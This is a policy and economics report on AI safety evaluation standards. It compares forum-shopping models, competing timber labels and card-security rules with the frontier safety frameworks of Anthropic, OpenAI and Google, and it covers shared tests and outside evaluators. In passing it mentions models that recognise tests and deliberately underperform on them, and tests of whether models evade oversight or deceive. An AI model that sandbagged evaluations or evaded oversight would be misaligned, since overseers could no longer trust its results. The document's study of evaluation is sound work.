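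OpenAI researchers say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the results of traditional safety tests may correlate poorly with behaviour in real use, because the tests cover too few situations, represent real use badly and are recognisable to models. They propose simulating how a new model would behave after release, using real conversations with the identifying details removed.

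Some safety tests can be judged later by how models behave in real use. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that tests of fairly common failures are useful, though OpenAI was judging its own tests.

Rare catastrophes don't offer the same opportunity to check a test against what happens. If a developer withholds a model because it scored too high on a weapons test, nobody finds out whether it would have helped an attacker. If the developer releases a model that passed and no catastrophe follows, the test may have been right or the public may have been lucky.

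Developers also hold most of the evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see this evidence because user conversations are private. A developer can therefore check its tests against real behaviour, which the sponsor of an open standard usually can't do. This gives proprietary tests an advantage in quality that an outside coalition can't easily match unless developers share data or run the comparison for it.

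Evaluators also disagree about what a test at the end of development can show. Developers have often given outsiders access only to the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, since even a perfect test of the finished model would miss harm that the model did during development.

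Even experts' overall verdicts can change for reasons that have little to do with scores. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found similar doubts in September, reporting many open questions about the state of the science as outside evaluation expands.

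When developers can't judge which tests are better, they may follow a coalition they respect. But they also have a reasonable excuse to keep their own tests, since nobody can show that the shared one is better. The main reasons to join are then comparability and cost, which matter more on some layers than on others.

### How adoption affects each layer

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. They describe what existing users gain or lose when another organisation adopts the same standard.

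| Layer | Network effect | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Software and result formats | Strong for evaluators, weaker for developers | Evaluators can reuse code and skills, but converters are cheap and developers can run several packages |
| Test content: published questions | Positive at first, then often negative | Scores are comparable, but wider use brings leakage, tuning and recognition |
| Test content: secret questions | Weak to moderate | Scores are comparable and leak less, but users must trust the custodian |
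| Thresholds | Weak for developers, strong for regulators and insurers | A verdict has the same meaning everywhere, but developers gain little from a competitor's use of it |
| Procedure and access | Moderate to strong | Evaluators can repeat the same audit at lower cost, though published aims may help developers to tune their models |
| Auditor qualifications | Moderate | A qualification is worth more when more developers and regulators accept it |

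## What happens when certification standards compete for adopters?

A developer that adopts a threshold for dangerous capabilities agrees to a rule that may one day stop it from selling its best model, whereas a company that joined the VHS group agreed to build a certain kind of recorder. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer the more lenient of two standards, however well the stricter one works. Timber companies and shops that take payment cards have faced similar rules for decades, and economists have studied how companies choose who certifies them.

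### Choosing a friendly judge

In law, forum shopping is when someone looks for the court most likely to rule in their favour. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) applies the idea to owners of a product or technology who have to persuade sceptical users. The owner picks a certifier, which studies the product and decides whether to endorse it. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care mostly about users, while others sympathise with the owner.

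*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) sets out a simple model in which the product's value to users is a + b + c. Here a is what everyone already knows about the product, including its reputation, b is the hidden quality that only the certifier can discover, and c is the value of any concessions the owner makes, such as licensing its patents for free.

The certifier endorses the product if

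a + b + c + α·π ≥ 0

where π is the owner's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A certifier with α = 0 considers only the users. One with a high α will endorse some products that users would be better off without. Users know this and discount the endorsement accordingly. They can't see b, but they can work out the average b of the products this certifier passes, and they adopt if a + c plus that average is at least zero.

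Suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the owner makes no concessions and earns 10 if users adopt. The table shows the friendliest certifier that users would still believe.

| Reputation (a) | Highest believable α | Lowest b that passes | Average b of those that pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Any | No minimum needed | 0 | 100% |
| −2 | 0.8 | −6 | 2 | 80% |
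| −5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| −8 | 0.2 | 6 | 8 | 20% |

An owner with a reputation of −5 would like to use the certifier with α = 0.8, which would pass the product whenever b was above −3. But the average b of such products is 3.5, too little to offset the owner's reputation of −5, so users would ignore the endorsement. Users would believe the certifier with α = 0.2, but it would fail the product 65% of the time. The owner therefore chooses α = 0.5.

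Concessions are more useful to owners with weak reputations. Suppose a concession is worth 1.5 to users and costs the owner 3. The owner with a reputation of −8 would then need a hidden quality of 3 instead of 6, which would raise its chance of passing from 20% to 35% and its expected profit from 2 to 2.45. The owner with a reputation of −2 would raise its chance from 80% to 95%, but its expected profit would fall from 8 to 6.65, so it would concede nothing.

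Applied to AI, the model predicts that a well-regarded developer will choose a sympathetic evaluator and concede little to it, while a newcomer will need a stricter evaluator and may have to give it more access. A certificate from a strict evaluator therefore doesn't show that its holder is safer than a well-regarded competitor certified by a lenient one. In each row where users need persuading, the endorsed product is on average only just worth adopting, because the owner has chosen the most lenient certifier that would still persuade them.

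Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards organisations in computing, telecommunications and electronics. As they expected, organisations that were friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions. The relationship was stronger in fields with many competing organisations. This fits an extension of their model, in which the relationship can reverse if owners have few certifiers to choose from. AI has few experienced evaluators, so the relationship may be weaker there. The sample also left out organisations that had already failed, and the concessions concerned patents, not safety.

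Safety evaluation differs from the model in other ways too. The owner in the model doesn't know b, whereas a developer usually knows more about its own system than any outsider does. Users in the model also judge reputation correctly. Real users may not, and if they think too well of a developer, they will accept a more lenient evaluator than they should.

Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulators can't improve on the private choice of certifier when a standard is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when a standard is attractive. Their conclusions don't carry over to tests for catastrophic risks, because their economic model leaves out losses to people who neither use nor own the AI model, such as those who might be attacked with a weapon it helped to build.

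### Two labels for the same timber

In 1992, governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a convention to protect forests. Environmental groups including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund responded in 1993 by founding the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) with social organisations and some timber companies and retailers. FSC sets standards for forest management and accredits auditors to check them. *Forest Certification in Boreal Forests* (McDermott, Elbakidze and colleagues, 2023) reports that FSC's members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers with equal power. FSC's standards are open by the definition used for AI evaluations, because no single user controls them.

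The American Forest and Paper Association, the timber industry's trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year after FSC. Fischer and Lyon say in *Competing Environmental Labels* that SFI gave companies more flexibility. Environmental groups called it a sham, and in May 2005 several took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times calling it "a historic greenwashing effort".

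Meanwhile, SFI had begun to look more like FSC. It started as a code of conduct for the association's members. According to the Georgia Forestry Commission, it added outside certification and a product label in 2002 and became fully independent of the association in 2007. The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an international umbrella for national schemes and FSC's main competitor, endorsed SFI in 2005.

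*Seeing the trees for the forest* (Depoorter and Marx, 2022) reports that FSC's certified area rose from 21 million hectares in 2000 to 200 million in 2019. Growth slowed from an average of 18% a year until 2013 to 1.7% a year afterwards. PEFC stayed ahead of FSC throughout the later period.

| Date | FSC, million hectares | PEFC, million hectares | FSC's share of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|
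| About 2012 | 143 | 232 | 38% |
| April 2020 | 211 | 325 | 39% |
| 2024 | About 158 | About 296 | 35% |

The 2012 figures come from Fischer and Lyon, and the 2020 figures from McDermott and colleagues. The last row is approximate because it converts percentages of the world's forest, from Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area*, into hectares. Part of FSC's fall after 2020 came from Russia, where it suspended trade in certified wood in 2022.

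PEFC has also stopped growing. PEFC (2025) reported 296 million certified hectares in December, almost half of them (145 million) under SFI in Canada and the United States. In May, Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World’s Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026) reported that PEFC's certified area had shrunk by 1.2 million hectares over twelve months.

Neither FSC nor PEFC has set off a bandwagon like the one behind VHS, and FSC's share of certified forest was almost the same in 2020 as in 2012. Many forest owners hold both certificates. The two organisations estimated that about 95 million hectares were certified under both schemes in mid-2020 (PEFC, 2021), which was 45% of FSC's certified forest.

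### Did competition lower the standards?

Competing certifiers do not always race to the bottom, each relaxing its rules to take adopters from the other. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* compared the American rules of two forestry certifiers, FSC and SFI, on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. Both sets of rules became more prescriptive, meaning that they specified in more detail what companies had to do. FSC's rules did so faster, which widened the gap between them.

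However, the requirements FSC added were more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. An industry scheme can therefore become stricter on paper for years without requiring much that its members would rather not do. The study measured rules, not the condition of forests, and SFI's additions may still have done some good.

Even if neither scheme relaxes its rules, the weaker one can reduce the total benefit by attracting companies that would otherwise have met the stricter one. Suppose a strict label requires 10 units of environmental improvement of each company and five companies adopt it, for a total of 50. Then a weaker label appears that requires 4 units. Three of the five companies switch to it, and three unlabeled companies adopt it. The total falls to 44, although eight companies now have a label instead of five. If five unlabeled companies had adopted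 it instead of three, the total would have risen to 52.

Fischer and Lyon show with a fuller model that competition between labels can increase or reduce environmental protection, even when the labels are completely accurate and buyers understand them. In their later model, from *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016), competition between pass-or-fail labels may increase protection. But when both sponsors offer graded labels, such as silver and gold, competition always gives less protection than the environmental group's label would alone. This might be a warning to AI evaluators who plan to award grades, though the result depends on the market having only two kinds of producer.

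### How the card networks agreed

Payment card networks began with separate security rules and later adopted a common standard. According to Worldpay, Visa announced a security programme in 1999 for businesses that took payments online, and put it into effect in 2001. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had their own programmes. A shop that accepted several kinds of card had to comply with each network's programme, and many struggled to do so.

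In 2004, Visa and Mastercard jointly produced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has twelve basic requirements, such as running a firewall and changing suppliers' default passwords. On September 7, 2006, they handed it to the new PCI Security Standards Council, which they had founded with American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB. The council says the founders share its ownership and governance equally.

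The IT History Society records that each founding network adopted PCI DSS as the technical requirements of its own compliance programme and agreed to recognise assessors certified by the council. But each kept its own programme, and Visa's *Security Standards* says that Visa still manages enforcement itself. In AI evaluation terms, the networks agreed on a common test and common qualifications for auditors, and left each network to decide the consequences of failure.

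Shops had little choice about adopting the standard, because they take cards under contracts with banks, and the banks have to follow the card networks' rules. A shop that refused to comply risked losing its ability to take Visa and Mastercard, which few could do without.

### Why timber stayed divided

The card networks converged and the forest certification schemes didn't, mainly because of what their sponsors wanted. The card networks all wanted shops to lose less data, and a common rule served each of them about equally well. FSC's founders and the American timber industry disagreed about how much companies should give up to protect forests, so a merger would have required one side to concede. Duplicated work can't fully explain why the card networks converged, because forest owners with two certificates also had to satisfy two sets of rules.

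The card networks also wrote rules mostly for others to follow. If they made the standard easier to meet, shops would save money, but the networks would face more fraud. The timber association wrote rules for its own members, who would pay for every additional requirement.

Timber companies could also choose between labels because many of their customers, and often governments, accepted either one. In 2007 Germany set a target for 80% of its forest to meet "high-quality environmental standards", and the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, counts both FSC and PEFC towards it. A forest owner lost little by choosing the easier label when both satisfied the same policy. Visa, by contrast, didn't let a shop choose a rival's weaker security rules.

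Frontier developers are more like the timber companies. They would help write a common standard and also have to obey it, and they disagree about how dangerous their models are. Like the card networks, they could probably agree on result formats, test procedures and auditors' qualifications, where a shared rule saves everyone work. They are more likely to split over thresholds, as the foresters did over how strict to be.

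### Growing by asking for less

A coalition that wants more members can improve its standard, pay people to join or loosen its requirements. Loosening a safety standard costs little and is hard to detect. JVC's engineers objected when Matsushita's four-hour recorder made the picture worse, but buyers could judge the picture for themselves. Customers have no such way to tell that a coalition has dropped the hardest part of a weapons test.

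Network effects make the problem worse. A lenient standard starts with an advantage among developers that dislike strict rules. Each developer that adopts it gives regulators and customers more reason to ask for it, until the strict standard seems niche.

A sponsor that keeps its standard strict can also face a rival. Fischer and Lyon describe a dilemma in which only a few companies can meet a strict standard, while a standard that most can meet may achieve little. Whichever the first sponsor chooses, a rival can offer the other. This has happened in construction as well as forestry. LEED, a nonprofit group's environmental standard for buildings, restricts certain plastics and forest products, so a coalition of industry groups promoted a weaker standard called Green Globes. The standards body that AI companies are planning will also have to choose how much to require of its members.

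Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, accept that companies may favour lenient standards bodies but think this danger is manageable. They argue that companies will voluntarily adopt stricter rules if they expect the government to impose worse ones otherwise. Forestry supports this only weakly, since FSC began because governments had failed to act, and SFI tightened its rules when no international convention was expected. The threat of regulation might be more credible in AI, but it works only while companies believe it.

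#### Can buyers insist on rigour?

In Lerner and Tirole's model, buyers have a good deal of power because an owner can't use a certifier that buyers don't believe. Large customers could use that power by accepting only a strict standard. Card networks imposed a similar requirement on shops, and the shops complied.

Retailers had less success with timber. Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, wrote FSC standards into its wood-buying policy, hoping to raise standards across the industry, but the vast majority of its suppliers rejected certification. Home Depot was a very large customer, but its suppliers had others and soon had another label to offer.

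Governments could sometimes do more as buyers or owners. Gabon announced in 2018 that companies would need FSC certification by 2022 to keep their logging permits, according to Depoorter and Marx. In Bolivia, adoption fell from 2006 as the government and international organisations withdrew support and the 2008 financial crisis cut demand. A buyer's requirement therefore seems to work when the seller has no alternative buyer and the requirement stays in place.

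AI customers also have less reason to demand strict tests than the card networks had. A bank would suffer if an AI model leaked its customers' data, but a strict test of whether the model can help someone build weapons would mostly benefit other people.

#### Does a certifier's reputation keep it honest?

A certifier that passes everything should eventually lose its value to the companies that pay it, but that still leaves it a lot of room to be lenient. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, modelled a certifier with no competitors and found that its profit is highest when its reputation for accuracy is neither very low nor very high. Good sellers want an accurate certifier because it will recognise their quality, but bad sellers avoid it, so the certifier loses their fees.

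An established certifier may also keep its users despite some decline in quality. *Intermediaries revisited* points out that a new competitor needs time to build a reputation and that users face switching costs. Because these barriers make the established certifier's position valuable, they also give it a reason to avoid outright scandal.

SFI's history fits this mixture. After critics attacked its independence, SFI brought in outside auditors and separated from the trade association, though the dates alone can't prove that the criticism caused the changes. Its structure then closely resembled FSC's, and the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* called the two "very similar in many regards". But the requirements SFI added tended to be the cheaper ones. Reputational pressure seems to have worked best on features that outsiders could easily check, such as who sat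 on the board. An AI evaluator under similar pressure might publish its ownership and funding long before it made its tests harder.

#### Can a low floor rise later?

A coalition might reasonably accept an easy standard at first so that everyone joins, then tighten it once leaving has become difficult. Forestry offers some evidence that a standard that starts easy can become stricter. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative went from a code of conduct to a certification scheme with outside audits, and the Forest Stewardship Council reviews its standards every five years.

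But members can leave when a standard becomes stricter. FSC began to require companies to keep at least 80% of the intact forest in their certified areas in its natural state. In Russia, logging concessions that contained such forest then became less likely to obtain or keep FSC certification than those without it. The change also appeared to help conserve intact forest in the concessions that stayed, but FSC had fewer members, so the net effect is uncertain.

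Raising the requirement for a basic grade can even reduce how much a sponsor can require for the top grade. In Fischer and Lyon's model of graded labels, buyers will pay less extra for the top grade when the basic grade is already good. Each unit the sponsor adds to the basic requirement lowers the most it can require for the top grade by one unit, because capable producers would otherwise settle for the basic grade. AI developers might respond similarly if customers came to treat the minimum standard as good enough.

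The card networks could tighten their rules because shops couldn't easily leave. A voluntary coalition of developers can raise its threshold only as far as the most reluctant of its important members will accept, unless something outside the coalition makes it hard to leave. It would help if members agreed at the start on a schedule for raising the threshold, before they know which of them it will hurt.

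### Who can afford to comply?

Standards could also become too strict, because leading developers might write rules that they can follow easily and smaller competitors can't. Much of the cost of an audit is fixed, so a $2 million evaluation would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $1 billion and 20% at one that earns $10 million.

Some rules would also exclude open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A standard might require a developer to monitor how people use its model or to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own computers can meet these requirements, but an open-weight developer cannot once people have copies, even if its model poses little danger.

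Forest certification shows how such a barrier can arise without anyone intending it. McDermott and colleagues report that the paperwork and annual audits favour large companies in rich countries, and can shut small producers out of the best markets even if they manage their forests well. By 2019, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had certified more than 10% of the forest in high-income countries but 0.02% in low-income ones. This happened even though FSC was founded partly to protect forest communities and gave half its votes to the global South.

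Mueller and Yoo argue that a vague law can be worse for small companies than a detailed standard. Under a vague law, companies face penalties without being told how to avoid them, and only large companies can afford the specialists to work it out. A detailed standard gives everyone the same instructions. PCI DSS probably helped small shops in this way, at least compared with having to follow several programmes at once.

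Mueller and Yoo's reply is more convincing for procedures than for thresholds. A small developer benefits from free test software and a clear list of what auditors need, but not from a requirement designed around a competitor's business. A standard could limit the burden by requiring its expensive tests only for models above a certain capability level. Most small companies would then be exempt, but a small developer with a very capable open-weight model would still have to run the tests, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that released it.

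Small groups of companies can write standards faster than traditional standards bodies, but Chiao and colleagues note that people often find a traditional body's approval more convincing. A few frontier developers could therefore produce a standard quickly, but smaller companies and the public would have good reason to distrust it.

### When competitors agree on rules

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree on, even as members of a standards body. The cases Chiao and colleagues describe concern members who hid patents from such a body. Dell, the computer maker, belonged to a group that approved a design for faster graphics in 1992. Its representative certified knowing of no patent that the design would infringe. After manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with the design, Dell began telling them they were infringing a patent it had obtained in 1991, according to the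 US Federal Trade Commission. Dell settled in November 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent against the manufacturers.

The memory-chip designer Rambus did better in court. It took part in a standards group from 1992 to 1996 without disclosing an important patent application, and its executives discussed demanding licences once the standard was established. A trial court found that Rambus had committed fraud, but an appeals court disagreed in 2003 because the group's rules had required members to disclose very little. An AI standards body would be wise to write precise disclosure rules that cover financial stakes in evaluators and testing companies as well as patents.

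These cases don't settle how much competing developers may legally agree about safety. A promise by several competitors to withhold any model above a common threshold would attract more suspicion than an agreement on how to run and report a test, because the promise restricts what they sell. The suspicion would be greater still if the same companies had written the threshold and it kept newcomers out. Developers could reduce the legal risk by letting outsiders take part, publishing their reasons and leaving each release decision to the company concerned, but that last step would make the common threshold non-binding.

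## Which evaluation standards do AI developers use now, and who owns them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use their own rules to decide when a model is dangerous and what to do about it. The rules are similar in form, and the companies share some tests, software and outside evaluators. But each company owns the thresholds behind its release decisions.

### Three frameworks with one form

METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under such a policy, a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and adds safeguards when a model is close to having them. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including capability thresholds,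 tests for them, and measures to protect the model's weights and limit its misuse.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. OpenAI sets out its own approach in the *Preparedness Framework* and explains how it meets its legal duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

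All three companies have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Google's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
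| Upper threshold | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Point of comparison | The best AI models of 2023 (upper threshold) | Tools available in 2021 (lower threshold) | No generative AI |

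Anthropic and OpenAI could classify the same model differently, even though their thresholds look similar. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist develop a dangerous new virus but can't replace a world-leading specialist. It would reach OpenAI's upper threshold but not Anthropic's. Whether it reached Google's would depend on the virologist's resources and on how much harm the virus could do.

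The companies also measure harm differently. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. So even if two companies agreed on what a model could do, they might disagree about whether the potential harm was serious enough to count.

The thresholds for automated AI research are no easier to compare. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. A model reaches Google's highest threshold if it can do the work of "any team of researchers" at Google at roughly comparable cost, but "any team" could mean one team or every team.

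Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI research has probably doubled the speed of AI progress. In its example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Google's framework has a separate threshold for AI progress that is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it gives no multiple, so Google has more room to interpret its own results.

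### From a score to a release

All three companies use judgement to make the final decision. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a new threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and more expensive tests by outsiders.

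Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. After an alert, it usually adds safeguards. But if Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but outsiders have to trust Google's judgement that it was.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, and admits that companies may differ widely on what counts as strong.

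The release rules leave similar room for judgement. OpenAI doesn't release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. Its *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the top level, Critical. Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and it requires a safety case if a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous requests and measures against the theft of its models.

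A company that evaluates its own models may still do so strictly. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. OpenAI's policy is to treat a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule that out. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 similarly, though neither company had to follow the other's rule.

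#### Waiting for competitors

Google's rules allow it to consider what is already on the market. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. One developer's lenient decision can therefore lead another developer to be more lenient, even if neither has adopted the other's standard.

Until Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it promised to bring the risks from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused, careless ones might set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are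 doing the same.

Google makes a similar point about protecting models from theft. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but believes these recommendations will work only if the entire frontier AI field applies them.

Developers therefore gain from one another's adoption of strict safeguards, because a precaution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its competitors take it too. This is a better reason to agree on thresholds than the modest benefit of comparable test scores, but it also gives each developer a reason to wait for the others to go first. A common threshold would help mainly by letting each developer check that the others had kept to the agreement.

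#### Who can change the rules

Each company can rewrite its framework when it likes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and internal corporate bodies review the changes.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a published critique, welcomes the lower thresholds that Google added in April but calls the new governance section thin. It objects that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The same objection applies to the other two companies, though Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety case for their models and whether that case is good enough.

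### The tests that companies share

AI developers have adopted common biology tests more readily than common thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It listed at least ten biological and chemical tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's tests included the VCT virology test and part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. A later edition shows that OpenAI ran VCT on GPT-5, along with a version of ProtocolQA, another FutureHouse test.

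The VCT is the closest thing to a common standard for test content. Two competing developers have used it to assess models for release, and neither owns it.

But scores on tests with the same name aren't always comparable. OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA by making its questions open-ended. This probably made it a better test, because a model can't guess from a list of options, but scores on the adapted version aren't directly comparable with scores on the original.

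Other tests are private. GPT-5 also took an unpublished test of practical laboratory knowledge from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. More recently, OpenAI built Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so models could not have learned the answers in training.

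But outsiders will find Bio-Probe hard to check or repeat. It has only 21 results, so each one makes up almost 5% of the test. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory, and says the same of EUREKA-Bench, its test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. That suggests OpenAI uses them for research and has not tied them to a release threshold.

Google builds its assessments around the levels in its own framework. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it assesses the critical level for weapons first and the lower level next, then adds further automated tests and independent external testing. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them. Even if Google used the same test questions as OpenAI, it would compare the results with different levels.

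AI developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, and others ran the rest, an average of about two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards.

Readers could compare these tests better if developers reported them in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a shared framework for reporting such tests. These reports were among the most detailed available, yet each included useful information that the others left out. A reporting standard like STREAM would be much easier to adopt than a common threshold, since companies would have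 to explain their tests but not change them.

### Grades and certificates

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024 to grade how safely chatbots respond to harmful requests. Its first version had 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime to weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons published half of the prompts for practice and kept the other half secret. AILuminate uses automated evaluators to check whether each response breaks the rules, then gives the chatbot one of five grades.

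Most of the grades depend on a comparison with reference models. If those models give unacceptable responses to 2% of the prompts, a system with a rate above 6% is graded Poor, between 3% and 6% Fair, between 1% and 3% Good, and below 1% Very Good. The top grade, Excellent, requires a rate below 0.1% whatever the reference models' rate. MLCommons can therefore make most of the grades harder to achieve by choosing safer reference models.

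AILuminate can't replace a threshold such as CB-2 because it measures what a finished chatbot says. A model that could explain how to make a weapon can still earn a good grade by refusing to. AILuminate competes more directly with the tests developers use to check their safeguards.

The published results are also weak evidence of adoption. MLCommons has graded systems from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, but a company can appear in the results without using the test in its own decisions. Google cooperated more actively with MLCommons in the double-blind pilot, but that pilot tested the method on a model already in public use, so it did not inform the decision to release the model.

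AIUC-1 is a commercial standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 and owns it. AIUC revises the standard about every three months, with advice from outside contributors. Anyone can read its requirements, which cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A company has to pass an audit and technical tests to earn a certificate.

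AIUC combines certification with insurance, which might give it a stronger incentive to test strictly than an ordinary certifier has. If an insured agent passes a weak test and then causes a loss, an insurer has to pay the claim. But this encourages strict testing only for losses that the policy covers. An insurer has good reason to check whether a customer-service agent will promise refunds it shouldn't, but much less reason to check whether the underlying model could help a terrorist.

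AIUC-1's natural customers are mostly companies that build products on top of models. A certificate may help one of them sell its product to a bank, but it doesn't help Anthropic or OpenAI decide whether to release their next model. So AIUC-1 could become very successful without displacing either developer's framework.

Commercial certifiers are helping to shape ideas about auditing frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* had contributors from AIUC and UL Solutions, a long-established product-safety company. They have relevant experience, but they could also benefit if developers had to buy more audits.

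### Software that anyone can run

UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source testing software, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that prompts the model or lets it work through a task, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can give the same questions to another model or replace the scorer without rewriting the rest.

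The best evidence that Inspect can displace another tool is that METR moved its evaluations to Inspect from Vivaria, the software it had built to run long tasks. Vivaria was also open, so this isn't a case of an open tool displacing a closed one. METR chose to join a larger project even though Vivaria worked and suited its needs.

Developers have also built on Inspect. Anthropic used it to build Petri, an open tool it released in October 2025. In Petri, one model probes another through simulated conversations and a third scores the transcripts. Anthropic reported that UK AISI had used an early version when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's published tests of whether models can evade oversight are also available for Inspect.

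These examples show that developers use Inspect to share their research, but not that Anthropic or Google relies on it for most internal tests. Inspect may influence releases mainly through evaluators. METR has assessed models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

OpenAI had tried to start an open project in March 2023, when it published its Evals software with GPT-4. It invited outsiders to contribute tests and promised developers priority access to GPT-4 for exceptional contributions. As the project's sponsor, OpenAI was rewarding early adopters with access instead of money. But it controlled the official version, and a competitor would have had little reason to help build better tests for OpenAI's models.

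### Terms for outside evaluators

Developers usually decide when to bring in outside assessors and on what terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when it needs them. Outside assessors can confirm a company's claims, use independent methods or supply missing expertise.

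The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for GPT-5, including METR, SecureBio, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They examined risks ranging from biological weapons to deception. The testers could publish their own findings, but OpenAI could first review and possibly redact them.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. It is rare for four competitors to accept a similar arrangement with the same evaluator. METR's report still omitted some supporting context and did not mark every omission, so readers could not tell all that was missing.

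*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer keep damaging findings from the public. The evaluator may then be allowed to say only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it also makes the published reviews more favorable than the full set.

#### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

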